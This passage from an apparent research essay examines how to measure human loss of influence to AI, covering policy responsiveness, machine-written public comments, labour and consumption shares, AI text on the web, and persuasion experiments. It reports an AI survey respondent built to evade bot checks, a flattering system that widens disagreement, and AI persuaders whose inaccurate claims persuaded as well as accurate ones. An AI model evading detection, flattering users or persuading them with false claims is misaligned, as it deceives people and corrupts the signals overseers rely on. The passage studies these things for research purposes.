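These studies cover decades and would be a poor way to detect a recent loss of public influence. Gilens's data contain about 81 proposals a year. With only one year's data, the standard errors would rise from 0.08 to about 0.38, so even an effect as large as the 0.76 for the affluent would be barely distinguishable from zero. Researchers would also have to wait four years to see which proposals succeeded, so they couldn't measure the public's influence in 2026 until 2030.

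A model that the political scientist Christopher Wlezien set out in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995) can use yearly data. The public compares the amount of policy it wants, *P**, with the amount it is getting, *P*, and asks for the difference:

*R* = *P** − *P*.

People can say whether the government spends too little, too much or about the right amount on defence, though few could name the budget they would like. If the system works, officials raise spending when the public wants more of it (a high *R*), and the higher spending then lowers *R*.

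Suppose the public wants spending of 100, the government spends 80, and each year it makes up half of what the public asks for. The loop can break in two places:

| Year | Working loop | Officials ignore the public | The public doesn't notice policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | spends 80, public asks for 20 more | 80, asks for 20 | 80, asks for 20 |
| 2 | 90, asks for 10 | 80, asks for 20 | 90, asks for 20 |
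| 3 | 95, asks for 5 | 80, asks for 20 | 100, asks for 20 |
| 4 | 97.5, asks for 2.5 | 80, asks for 20 | 110, asks for 20 |

In the last column, officials do everything the public asks and still overshoot, because people are reacting to an outdated idea of what current policy is. A study of elections and parliamentary votes would not detect this problem.

Wlezien found the thermostatic pattern in American opinion on spending, most clearly on defence. In *Degrees of Democracy*, Soroka and Wlezien (2010) extended the work to Britain and Canada and argued that the public reacts less where several levels of government share responsibility, because people find it harder to see which level is doing what. A recent change in opinion on immigration also looks thermostatic. Gallup found that the share of Americans who wanted less immigration fell from 55% in 2024 to 30% in mid-2025, after the new administration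 sharply tightened border controls and stepped up deportations.

AI could damage the loop at either point. If laws and benefit decisions become too complicated or too personal for people to follow, the public will stop reacting to them. If officials learn what people want through channels full of machine-written text, they may react to something other than public opinion. The loop can also look healthy when it isn't, because *R* falls to zero both when policy moves towards what people want and when something persuades people to want what they already have.

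The model can also produce false alarms. Public opinion may respond weakly to policy because many voters judge policy by which party is in office and people pay little attention to most subjects. On fisheries, for example, the response was probably weak before AI. The useful evidence would be an issue on which opinion and policy used to respond to each other and then stopped.

### Machine-written letters and comments

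Officials learn about public opinion from polls, letters, meetings and formal consultations. *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* (Lazar and Cuéllar, 2025) mentions that taking part in politics lets people send costly signals of commitment. A letter is informative largely because it takes effort to write. Suppose 2,000 people in one district and 200 in another strongly oppose a rule, and one in a hundred of them writes to their representative. One representative gets 20 letters and the other gets 2. If a campaign then sends 500 machine-written letters to each, the counts become 520 and 502. A sensible official would stop paying attention to the number of letters, and the 22 people who wrote their own would lose what influence they had.

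Public participation can be faked without AI. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments sent to the Federal Communications Commission about its 2017 internet rules were fake. Many were easy to spot because they repeated the same phrases, a clue that AI removes. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, submitted 1,001 machine-written comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, more than half of the total. People he later tested could not tell such comments from human ones.

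*The Potential Impact of Emerging Technologies on Democratic Representation* (Kreps and Kriner, 2023) reports the largest field experiment. In 2020, Kreps and Kriner sent about 7,000 American state legislators more than 32,000 emails, some written by people and the rest by GPT-3, an early language model. Legislators' reply rates to the two kinds differed by less than two percentage points. This shows that machine-written letters can get attention, but not that they can change policy. Newer models write much better than GPT-3, but legislators may have become more suspicious.

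In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against rules meant to phase down gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules. The *Los Angeles Times* later reported that the campaign against them had used CiviClick, an AI-assisted advocacy platform, and that when the agency contacted a small number of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written the comments. The comments may not have swung the vote, since industry groups and local officials had also lobbied hard, and these few denials don't show that most of the comments were fake. The software may have helped many people send a message they agreed with but would never have found time to write.

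Officials who receive more text than they can read also turn to AI. In May 2025 the British government announced that a tool called Consult had sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, with results nearly identical to those of human officials. The officials had checked the themes it proposed. This seems a reasonable use of AI, and a tired official skimming 2,000 responses would also miss things.

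A list of themes may leave out important points that few people raise. If only one nurse among the 2,000 respondents notices that a rule would accidentally make a common treatment illegal, her point may not be listed as a theme. Agencies could test for this by planting a few responses that make an important and unusual point, then checking whether it reaches the person who decides. They could also have officials read a random sample of responses in full. When AI also drafts the rule, as in the American cases from the last section, a citizen's objection might pass from one system to another without any person reading it.

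AI also threatens the surveys that all these measures depend on. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Sean Westwood reported that an AI respondent he built passed 99.8% of the checks that pollsters use to catch bots and careless people. He calculated that 10 to 52 fake responses would have been enough to flip the predicted winner in each of seven close national polls before the 2024 election.

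Random error in polls could make the public look less influential than it is. If error made up half of the variation in measured support, a regression on support alone would find half the true β, even if officials were as responsive to the public as before. Targeted fake responses could have the opposite effect. If an industry got its way with Congress and also filled the polls with its own views, policy would look very responsive to the public. Researchers who want to track influence over the next decade will probably need to check online surveys against some done in person or by post, even though these are expensive.

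Lazar and Cuéllar warn against blaming too much on such tools. They judge that synthetic content has been "more or less irrelevant so far" to the fate of democracies, because democracies face so many other threats. They also note that when a technology helps one side in an election, the other side soon adopts it. That is less reassuring for consultations, because even if two campaigns that each send 20,000 letters cancel each other out, the official still cannot find the 20 people who wrote their own.

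### Democratic decline with human causes

Democracy has been weakening in many countries, and people could easily mistake this for an effect of AI. The V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, which asks thousands of experts to rate countries' institutions, publishes the most detailed yearly data. Its 2026 report estimates that democracy is back to its 1978 level for the average person worldwide, according to the summary in beSpacific's *Democracy Report 2026*. The report counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, and Democracy Without Borders gives the share of people living in autocracies as 74%. Such population figures depend heavily on a few large countries. India, which V-Dem classes as an autocracy, has more than a sixth of the world's population.

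The United States had the steepest recent decline among established democracies. Its score on V-Dem's index of liberal democracy dropped 24% in 2025, and its rank fell from 20th to 51st of 179 countries, according to *US democracy score drops 24% in a single year*. The V-Dem Institute also lists Italy and the United Kingdom among the countries where democracy has recently begun to decline.

Some political scientists doubt such ratings. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) found little sign of a worldwide decline in more objective indicators, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and suggested that experts might have become gloomier. But their data end before 2025, so they don't cover the American decline.

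The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) attributes the American decline to a president concentrating power and dismantling checks on it, while elections remained largely unaffected. Whether or not one accepts this account, it describes power moving to a few people rather than away from people altogether. In a regression, the president's wishes would then predict policy better, whereas a loss of influence to AI would make everyone's wishes predict it worse.

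This difference would be hard to detect in practice. Average citizens, the affluent and interest groups together explained only 7.4% of the variation in Gilens and Page's policy outcomes, long before AI had any part in government. The other 92.6% comes from sources such as presidents, party leaders, court rulings, accidents and errors in the data. AI could become a large influence without obviously changing that unexplained share.

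The two kinds of loss can also occur together. If a president replaced reluctant officials with software that follows orders, V-Dem's experts would probably record a decline, but no one could tell from their ratings how much of the decline depended on the software.

Researchers could learn more if governments recorded what their AI systems recommended before each decision. They could then add those recommendations to the regression, beside the preferences of citizens, the affluent and interest groups. They would face the same difficulty as before, because a system that officials had designed to reflect public opinion would usually agree with the public. The informative cases would be those in which the two disagreed, and researchers would need many of them.

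## Measuring how far the economy depends on people

Governments have published economic statistics for far longer than anyone has tried to count who makes decisions, so the statistics offer a better baseline. If institutions serve people partly because they need people's work and spending, figures on both should also give some warning as that need shrinks.

### The labour share

The labour share is the part of national income paid to people for work. Statisticians add up wages, benefits and employers' payroll taxes, then divide the total by the value of output. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put the American share at 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. In November the bureau published 53.0% for the third quarter, which The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) also reports as a record low.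 Both quarters can be record lows only if the bureau had since revised the second-quarter figure upwards, so a change of a few tenths of a point between quarters means little. Over a full year the share fell by 1.6%, or a little under one percentage point, according to FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026).

This series measures workers' share of the output of nonfarm businesses, which produce about 76% of gross domestic product (GDP). News reports often call it workers' share of GDP, though it leaves out government, nonprofit organisations and owner-occupied housing. Kulveit and colleagues say that labour's share of American GDP has stayed at around 60% for over a century, but they use a different series that covers the whole economy.

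The United Nations' International Labour Organization (ILO) estimates that workers' share of global income fell slowly, from 53.0% in 2015 to 52.6% in 2025. Roadblock Radio puts the loss at about $196 a year per worker, adjusted for price differences between countries. Gulf News' *Workers see dramatic fall in share of global income* reported a share of 52.3% from an earlier edition of the ILO's figures, but the ILO revises its estimates, so the higher current figure is not evidence of a recovery. UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers’ share of wealth* (2024) reported that, in that earlier edition, output per hour had grown 58% since 2004 and labour income 53%.

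Self-employed people make the labour share hard to compute. Suppose a plumber works 2,000 hours and earns $90,000, partly for her work and partly as a return on her van and tools, but nobody records the split. American statisticians assume that she earns the same hourly pay as employees in her sector. If those employees earn $30 an hour, the statisticians count $60,000 as labour income and the other $30,000 as capital income. The economists Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin estimated in 2013 that about a third of the fall in the published American labour share came from how statisticians counted self-employment income.

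Housing distorts the measures that cover the whole economy. Statisticians treat homeowners as landlords who rent to themselves, and count this rent almost entirely as capital income. When rents rise, labour's share of GDP falls even if employers need as many workers as before. Matthew Rognlie found in 2015 that housing accounted for the long-run rise in capital's share of income in large rich economies, once he subtracted depreciation.

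Depreciation, the wear and ageing of equipment, matters when measuring labour's share because replacing a worn-out machine makes nobody richer. Suppose an economy produces 100, pays workers 60 and loses 10 to depreciation. Labour's share is 60% of gross output, or 60/90 = 67% of output after depreciation. If workers later get 56 out of 100 and depreciation rises to 16, the gross share falls to 56%, but the net share is 56/84, still 67%. AI chips lose their value within a few years, so heavy spending on them will tend to push down the gross share, which is the one reported in headlines.

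### A decline that began before AI

American workers' share of income was 66.2% at the end of 1960, according to Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026). Popular Information's *a new low for american workers* (2026) puts it at 63.9% in early 2000, and since 2010 it has mostly been between 54% and 57%. Most of the fall therefore happened between 2000 and the early 2010s, a decade before ChatGPT. Gregory Daco, an economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks even the recent growth in output per hour mostly predates AI (cited in Roytburg's *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, 2026).

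*Minimum Wages, Firm Size Distribution, and the Labor Share* (2025) reviews economists' explanations for the fall in labour's share of income. Computers and other equipment became cheaper, so firms bought more of them in place of labour. Rich countries moved labour-intensive production abroad. Firms also gained more power to charge above cost, and by one estimate average markups rose from 21% in 1980 to 61% in 2016. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) also cites weaker trade unions.

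Another explanation is that sales shifted to "superstar" firms, which employ few people relative to their sales. Suppose firm A pays 70% of its income to workers and firm B pays 30%. If A has 80% of the market, the labour share is 62%. If A's market share falls to 40%, the labour share falls to 46%, even though neither firm has changed how it produces.

These explanations overlap, and economists have not settled how much each contributed. Each cause affects people's leverage differently. Offshoring left the economy as dependent on workers as before, but in other countries, whereas cheap equipment replaced some workers. A further fall in the labour share would be weak evidence about AI unless researchers could rule out the older causes.

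The labour share can also fall while wages rise. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) presents a theoretical model that assumes AI competes with workers more than it assists them. A 10% increase in the stock of AI then raises wages by 0.35% and output by 1.38%, so labour's share drops by about 1%. Workers in the model are better off, but the economy depends on them slightly less.

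### Spending, and the missing AI share

The consumption share is household spending divided by GDP, about 70% in the United States. It is a rough guide to how much of the economy exists to supply what people buy. But it includes medical care that the government pays for and the rent that homeowners are counted as paying themselves, and it leaves out the other things people decide to buy together through taxes. It can also fall without machines taking over the economy's direction. The American share fell from over 70% in 1939 to under half in 1944 because the government was buying tanks and ships.

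The consumption share also depends on which people receive the income. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) uses Federal Reserve estimates that the richest fifth of Americans spend 0.8 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, while everyone else spends 7.5 cents. Because the richest fifth would own most of the gains, the paper calculates that each dollar of wealth added by AI profits would raise spending by only about 1.6 cents. The consumption share could therefore fall a long way even if all the income still went to people.

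Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring an "AI share" of GDP, separate from labour and capital. This is a sensible idea, but they give no formula. Official accounts have no such category, so they don't show when AI has taken over work from people. For example, a law firm might replace paralegals costing $300,000 a year with an AI service costing $50,000. The AI company spends part of the $50,000 on its own staff, which statisticians record as labour income, and most of the rest becomes capital income or payments to suppliers. The law firm's saving becomes profit or lower fees.

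One could measure the AI share by what buyers pay ($50,000 in this example) or by what people would have charged for the same work ($300,000). The first method can badly understate dependence on AI. If AI does the work of 1,000 people at $100 per person's work, and another 100 people earn $50,000 each, AI does about 91% of the work but accounts for only 2% of the income. Similarly, farming makes up a percent or two of GDP in rich countries, but everyone would starve without it. The second method can badly overstate dependence, because nobody would have bought most of the cheap work at human prices.

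Published figures for AI's share also need careful reading. In the model that links AI to wages, AI has an "income share" of 20.6%, but this is its share of the income that goes to labour and AI combined. Its share of all output is about 14%. Both figures rest on an assumption made to run the model, not on an estimate of how much AI earns today.

### Richer, with a smaller share

Relative disempowerment could go a long way in a decade without anyone becoming poorer. Suppose output grows 10% a year for ten years, and the spending that people direct starts at 70% of it and grows 2% a year:

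| Year | Total output | Spending people direct | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| 5 | 161 | 77 | 48% |
| 10 | 259 | 85 | 33% |

After ten years of 2% growth, people are 22% richer. Output has grown by a factor of 2.59, so their share is 85/259, or about 33%. They lose their majority during the fifth year, even though they are still getting richer.

The loss would matter most for things in limited supply. If people and AI-run organisations divide the available land in proportion to their spending, people's share falls from 70% to 33%. They can buy 22% more factory goods but less than half as much land, so relative disempowerment can turn into hardship even though total human income never falls.

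The starting figure of 70% is roughly the consumption share, and it probably understates how much people direct now, because they also decide on nearly all investment and government spending. If people started at 100%, the same growth rates would leave them with 47%.

Official statistics might not reveal such a decline. If accountants recorded the AI-directed spending as business investment, consumption would fall as a share of GDP, and many economists would interpret this as an investment boom. If AI systems spent the money on behalf of households that had stopped paying attention, the consumption share might not change at all. Detecting the decline would require data on who chose each large category of spending, and nobody collects that data.

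### Firms that use AI and workers who might lose by it

The United States Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of firms did, or 32% when weighted by employment, according to *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the unweighted figure had reached 22%. The weighted figure is much higher because big firms adopt AI first. If nine firms have 10 employees each, one firm has 110, and only the largest uses AI, then 10% of firms use AI but 55% of workers are at a firm that does.

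These figures are useful for tracking the spread of AI but are a poor measure of dependence on people. A bakery that drafts its advertisements with a chatbot counts as a user, and so does a bank that has automated its call centres. The Census Bureau also widened its question in late 2025 from producing goods and services to any business function, so figures from before and after the change are not comparable.

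The best-known evidence that AI is displacing workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), in which the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen studied records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They found that since late 2022 employment among people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. In their August 2026 update the gap is 19%, though they found no widespread displacement. Older workers in the same occupations have done much better.

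The 19% gap compares employment in the exposed occupations with employment elsewhere, so it does not mean that 19% of these young people lost their jobs. For example, the gap would be 19% if employment in the exposed occupations fell from 100 to 90 while employment elsewhere rose from 100 to 111. Much of the gap probably comes from firms hiring fewer beginners.

AI is also not the only possible cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic started cutting back. The Stanford team compared workers within the same firm, which controls for anything that affected the whole firm but not fully for a shock to one kind of job, such as a surplus of junior programmers.

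Other studies have found smaller effects. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations to official records and found almost no effect of chatbots on pay or hours. Denmark's labour market differs from that of the United States, and the chatbots they studied were much weaker than today's. Yale's Budget Lab reported in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in the United States was not changing much faster than it had when computers and the internet spread. But a measure covering all workers can easily miss a change among 22-year-olds in a few occupations. The studies are compatible if AI has so far made it harder to get a first job in some fields and had little effect on people who already have one.

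The effect is likely to be smaller in poorer countries for now. The Standard's *Global youth unemployment rises amid sluggish job creation and looming AI risk* (2026) reports an ILO estimate that 6.1% of jobs held by people aged 15 to 29 worldwide are in the occupations most exposed to AI. If a tenth of those jobs disappeared, it would affect 5.6 million young workers, about 0.6% of all young workers.

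### Machines as a source of demand

AI companies and their suppliers have become important customers. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Tom's Hardware count published after the companies' first-quarter results. That is a little over 2% of American GDP, though some of the money is spent abroad or on things unrelated to AI.

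Estimates of how much this spending adds to growth vary widely. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of American GDP in the first half of 2025 but 92% of its growth. But much of the equipment was imported. If a company spends $100 on servers and $80 of that goes to Taiwan, investment rises by $100, but statisticians subtract the $80 of imports, so GDP rises by only $20. Largely for this reason, Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs put the contribution of AI investment to American growth in 2025 at close to zero.

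An economy that grows mainly by building data centres could look like the one in the worked example. For now the resemblance is superficial, because human executives and investors choose to build the data centres and expect to earn the money back from customers. The worrying case is a "production web", the researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's term for automated companies that mostly trade with one another. Kulveit and colleagues cite Critch and Russell's argument that such companies would have no incentive to protect people, either as employers or as sellers. Economists could look for this in the tables that show what each industry buys from the others, by checking whether a growing share of AI companies' sales goes to firms that themselves mostly supply AI companies.

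Data on purchases by AI agents are very poor. *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) assembles figures on AI adoption, robots and electricity use, but it does not directly measure delegation to agents, and it says that comparable data on delegated AI tasks do not yet exist globally. The software company Salesforce estimated that AI and agents influenced about a fifth of online orders in the week around Black Friday in 2025. But "influenced" can include a recommendation on a shop's website, so the figure does not show how often software made the purchase.

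Consumer spending directs the economy only if it reflects what consumers want, so it matters how AI agents choose what to buy. Microsoft researchers built a simulated market, *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), in which AI agents bought from other AI agents. The buyers strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave sellers 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering something better. In a real market with such buyers, firms would invest in fast replies, but the official figures would still record every purchase as consumption by a human household.

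### Whether bottlenecks will keep people valuable

Many economists expect human work to stay valuable for a long time because most products require several tasks, and speeding up some of them makes the others more important. Suppose a report takes nine hours to write and one hour to check. If AI writes it in a few seconds, a person who used to finish one report in ten hours can now finish ten, and she may be able to charge more per hour. Code review at Anthropic became this kind of bottleneck.

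Economists express this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how readily firms switch between inputs when relative prices change. If AI's price falls by 1% relative to wages and firms raise their use of AI relative to labour by more than 1%, σ is above 1. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* shows that in its model more AI lowers labour's share of income when σ is above 1, raises it when σ is below 1, and leaves it unchanged when σ is exactly 1. In the extreme case where every report needs a human check and nothing else is scarce, nearly all the income goes to the checkers.

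The history of bank tellers shows how such a bottleneck can first protect workers and then disappear. Cash machines, which took over part of the teller's job, spread through the United States from the 1970s, and the number of tellers in an average urban branch fell from about 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004. But branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and total teller employment did not fall. Then customers began to bank on their phones and no longer needed the branch, and the number of tellers dropped steeply after about 2010.

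The argument for full substitution is that σ describes the technology of a given period and can change as technology does. In the example, AI that could also check reports would remove the bottleneck, and the human checker could charge no more than the AI's price for the same work. *We Won't Be Missed* (Pascual Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can eventually do all the work that growth depends on. Wages need not collapse in this model, because a worker is still worth the computing power it would take to replace her. But computing power keeps growing while the number of people does not, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

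The bottleneck argument seems right about a long transition in which AI still cannot do some necessary tasks, but it gives no reason to think that such tasks will always exist. How long the transition lasts depends on the last few of these tasks, which are also the hardest to forecast.

Some work might survive because customers want a person to do it. People may always prefer human priests, athletes and violinists. These jobs could provide a decent income but little leverage, since the rest of the economy would carry on if these workers went on strike. Laws that require a human signature do create a bottleneck, but they give every company that pays for the signatures a reason to lobby against the laws.

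### From dependence to bargaining power

The labour share is therefore a poor measure of how much trouble workers can cause by stopping work. In October 2024 about 45,000 American dockworkers, whose pay is a tiny part of GDP, shut ports from Maine to Texas. After three days employers offered a pay rise of about 62% over six years, and a later agreement limited the use of automated equipment. A much larger group whose members are easy to replace might win nothing. The most direct test of dependence would be to record how much of an organisation's normal output continues when its staff strike, and whether that share rises after it adopts AI.

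Legal rights also affect what workers can do with their leverage. The UN Statistics Division's *Decent work and economic growth* scores countries' respect for the right to organise and bargain from 0 (best) to 10 (worst). The global score was 4.83 in 2024, 6.4% worse than in 2015. As with the labour share, this change can be explained without AI, but it means that workers in many countries would face automation with weaker protection than they had a decade ago.

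Even strong bargaining power does not give workers control in the sense of setting goals and reliably reaching them. The dockworkers could stop the ports, but they could not decide what the country imported. Workers usually use such power to block a change or win concessions in return for accepting it, which is still very valuable in societies that direct themselves mainly by correcting mistakes.

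Owners of capital have a different kind of power from workers, and it could grow as workers' power shrinks. They appoint company boards, pay for lobbying and can move their money elsewhere. The richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares that households hold, so a shift of income from labour to capital would mostly transfer influence to them. A falling labour share could mean that a small group of people directs the economy more firmly than before. It could also mean that owners have handed every decision to AI systems and only receive the dividends. The national accounts don't distinguish between these cases, because they record a dividend the same way whoever ran the company.

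## Measuring AI's influence on beliefs, culture and wants

A shareholder can choose how to spend her dividends even if she never asks who runs the company. That choice gives her influence only if what she wants is in some sense her own. If an AI system had formed her wants, anyone measuring influence through spending, votes or public opinion would count the system's influence as hers.

Researchers have studied how much of the text people read comes from AI, and whether AI changes how people speak and write, what they believe, and what they want. There is less evidence on each of these topics than on the one before it. Researchers can count web pages by the million, but hardly anyone has measured changes in what people want.

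### Effect and direction

Books, teachers and friends change people too, but if they push in different directions, society as a whole may not move in any particular one. Before claiming that AI is moving people in a particular direction, researchers would want to know whether different users of the same system move towards the same position, whether the change lasts, and whether those users would endorse it once they learned how it came about.

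Suppose three people rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100, then talk to one of two AI systems. One system agrees with whatever its users already think, and the other argues for a rating of 70.

| Person | Before | After the flattering system | After the arguing system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 20 | 10 | 45 |
| Emil | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Farah | 80 | 90 | 75 |

The flattering system leaves the average at 50, so a study that compared only averages would miss that the gap between Dina and Farah grew from 60 points to 80. The arguing system raises the average to 60 and cuts the gap to 30. Studies therefore need to report the spread of opinions as well as the average. They also need a control group, because people who give an extreme answer partly by chance tend to give a milder one the next time, which can look like convergence.

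Convergence can be harmless. Three people who read the same train timetable will agree on when the train leaves, and all of them would be glad to have read it. Asking people whether they endorse a change helps to separate learning from steering, but the system may also have produced their approval. This also makes it harder to judge whether outcomes fit what people want.

### How much text comes from machines

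In August 2026, about 24% of public web pages contained text that AI had written or edited, according to Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. Their sample went back to 2019 and contained 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the web. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and then by 8.1 points a year.

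These estimates depend on software that detects AI text, and the software makes mistakes in both directions. Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI pages and wrongly flags 2% of human ones. If 100 pages out of 10,000 are really AI text, it flags 80 of them and 198 human pages, so it reports 2.8% when the truth is 1%. If 2,400 pages are AI text, it flags 1,920 of them and 152 human pages, and reports 20.7% when the truth is 24%. The same detector exaggerates AI text when it is rare and understates it when it is common. Anyone who knows both error rates can work backwards:

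true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate),

which gives (0.207 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 24%.

Visokay and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this correction, with two detectors and separate error rates for different kinds of page. They estimate the rate of false alarms from pages archived before 2022, when hardly anyone used language models. The rate of missed pages is harder to estimate because they rely on test collections of known AI text, and text from newer models may be less recognisable.

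Pew Research Center (2026) got a much lower figure from a similar archive. It ran one of the same detectors on 490,000 English pages and found strong signs of AI authorship in about 10% of those it sampled from July 2026, as reported in The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026). Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, the share was over a third. Most of the gap between 10% and 24% probably comes from Visokay and colleagues' correction for missed pages and from what each study counted as AI text. Pew's use of only English pages can't explain the gap, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages.

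Visokay and colleagues rank sites by how many important sites link to them. In the most central group, a few hundred domains such as Wikimedia's and the European Union's, 11.6% of pages contained AI text. In the least central group, made up of small business, local club and personal sites, 27.5% did. These are shares of pages, not of what people read. If people spent nine-tenths of their reading time on the most central group and the rest on the least central, about 13% of the pages they read would contain AI text. But Pew Research Center notes that the archive probably under-represents sites behind paywalls and logins, where people do much of their reading, and it contains no conversations with chatbots.

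Estimates of the share of AI text vary widely between outlets. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites earlier estimates of about 2.5% for Reddit posts up to July 2024 and roughly 40% for contributions to Medium and Quora. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025 that found AI text in about 9% of them, mostly in small local papers. They also cite Graphite, a marketing firm, which found a roughly constant AI share among new English articles from early 2025 to early 2026. A constant share of new articles can still raise the overall AI share as new pages replace old ones, but it doesn't explain why the overall share would rise faster than before, so the apparent acceleration deserves some caution.

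These counts measure exposure. The web sample included a Swedish rabbit breeder's site. If the breeder asked a chatbot to tidy up her own description of her rabbits, her page would count the same as an AI-written page that nobody read before it was published. A rising share shows that AI has more opportunities to shape culture, but it is little evidence of whether it does.

### Words that spread into speech

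ChatGPT's early overuse of the word "delve" gave researchers an unusual chance to track AI's influence on ordinary speech. Speech is better evidence of that influence than writing, where a person can paste in the word without adopting it. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that words language models use especially often, such as "significant", were becoming more common in talks at machine learning conferences as well as in papers. But academics often read their talks from prepared notes, which may also contain pasted text.

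Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for unscripted speech. A later version covers 824,634 podcast episodes (about 737,000 hours), which they selected with software trained to recognise spontaneous talk. To find words that AI uses more often than people do, they had GPT models polish texts from before ChatGPT and recorded which words became more frequent.

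They then estimated how often people would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never existed. To do this, they combined other words, which ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, into a mixture whose use had closely tracked that of "delve" before the release. For science and technology podcasts 13 to 18 months after the release, they estimated that 144 episodes contained "delve" for every 100 the mixture predicted, an effect of 44%. The effect was about 30% for education and business podcasts, only 9% for a general sample, and slightly negative for sport.

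In one experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" for "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud, using the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 3% had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words. The experiment shows that people pick up words from a chatbot without realising it, but not whether the effect lasts beyond a few minutes.

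The podcast data meet the test of shared direction, since speakers who had never met moved towards the same vocabulary, but they mostly fail the test of persistence. Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024, then fell to 15% below the level expected without ChatGPT in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in the general sample. By then the word had become notorious as a sign of AI text, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. Many speakers seem to have dropped the word once they knew where it came from, which suggests that they did not endorse the change.

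This is a small example of people noticing a drift and correcting it, but the word involved was one that newspapers and social media had mocked. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" drew less ridicule and have stayed above their expected levels. Saying "meticulous" more often harms nobody, but Yakura and colleagues reasonably ask what else might spread the same way, given that hundreds of millions of people talk to a few systems.

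### Whether AI makes writing more alike

In experiments, researchers usually measure homogenisation by converting each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then comparing the lists. Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write very short stories and let some of them get ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, but those stories were also more similar to one another. Each writer therefore had a reason to accept help that made the stories less varied as a group.

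How much AI assistance makes people's writing alike depends on the system. Padmakumar and He (2024) compared essays that people wrote alone, with GPT-3, and with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback. Only InstructGPT made the essays more alike. This suggests that developers' training choices matter more than AI assistance itself.

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) come closest to showing that AI shifts writing in a particular direction. They gave 118 people in India and the United States an AI system that suggested how to continue their sentences. The Indian participants' writing moved towards American styles more than the reverse, so the change was more than a general loss of variety. But all three experiments measured texts that people wrote with AI's help, so none of them establishes that people would keep writing alike without it.

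### Persuasion

AI writing assistants can affect people's opinions as well as their style. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant configured to favour one side. These people argued for that side more often, and their answers to a later survey leaned the same way.

The most thorough test of deliberate persuasion is Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had text conversations with either an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which. In three of the experiments they rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The table gives the average shift in points, compared with people who had chatted with an AI system about something non-political:

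| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had picked the issues, prepared for about eight hours and stood to win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place. They did slightly better afterwards, but the improvement could be due to chance.

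AI seems to have been more persuasive because it said more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

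In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

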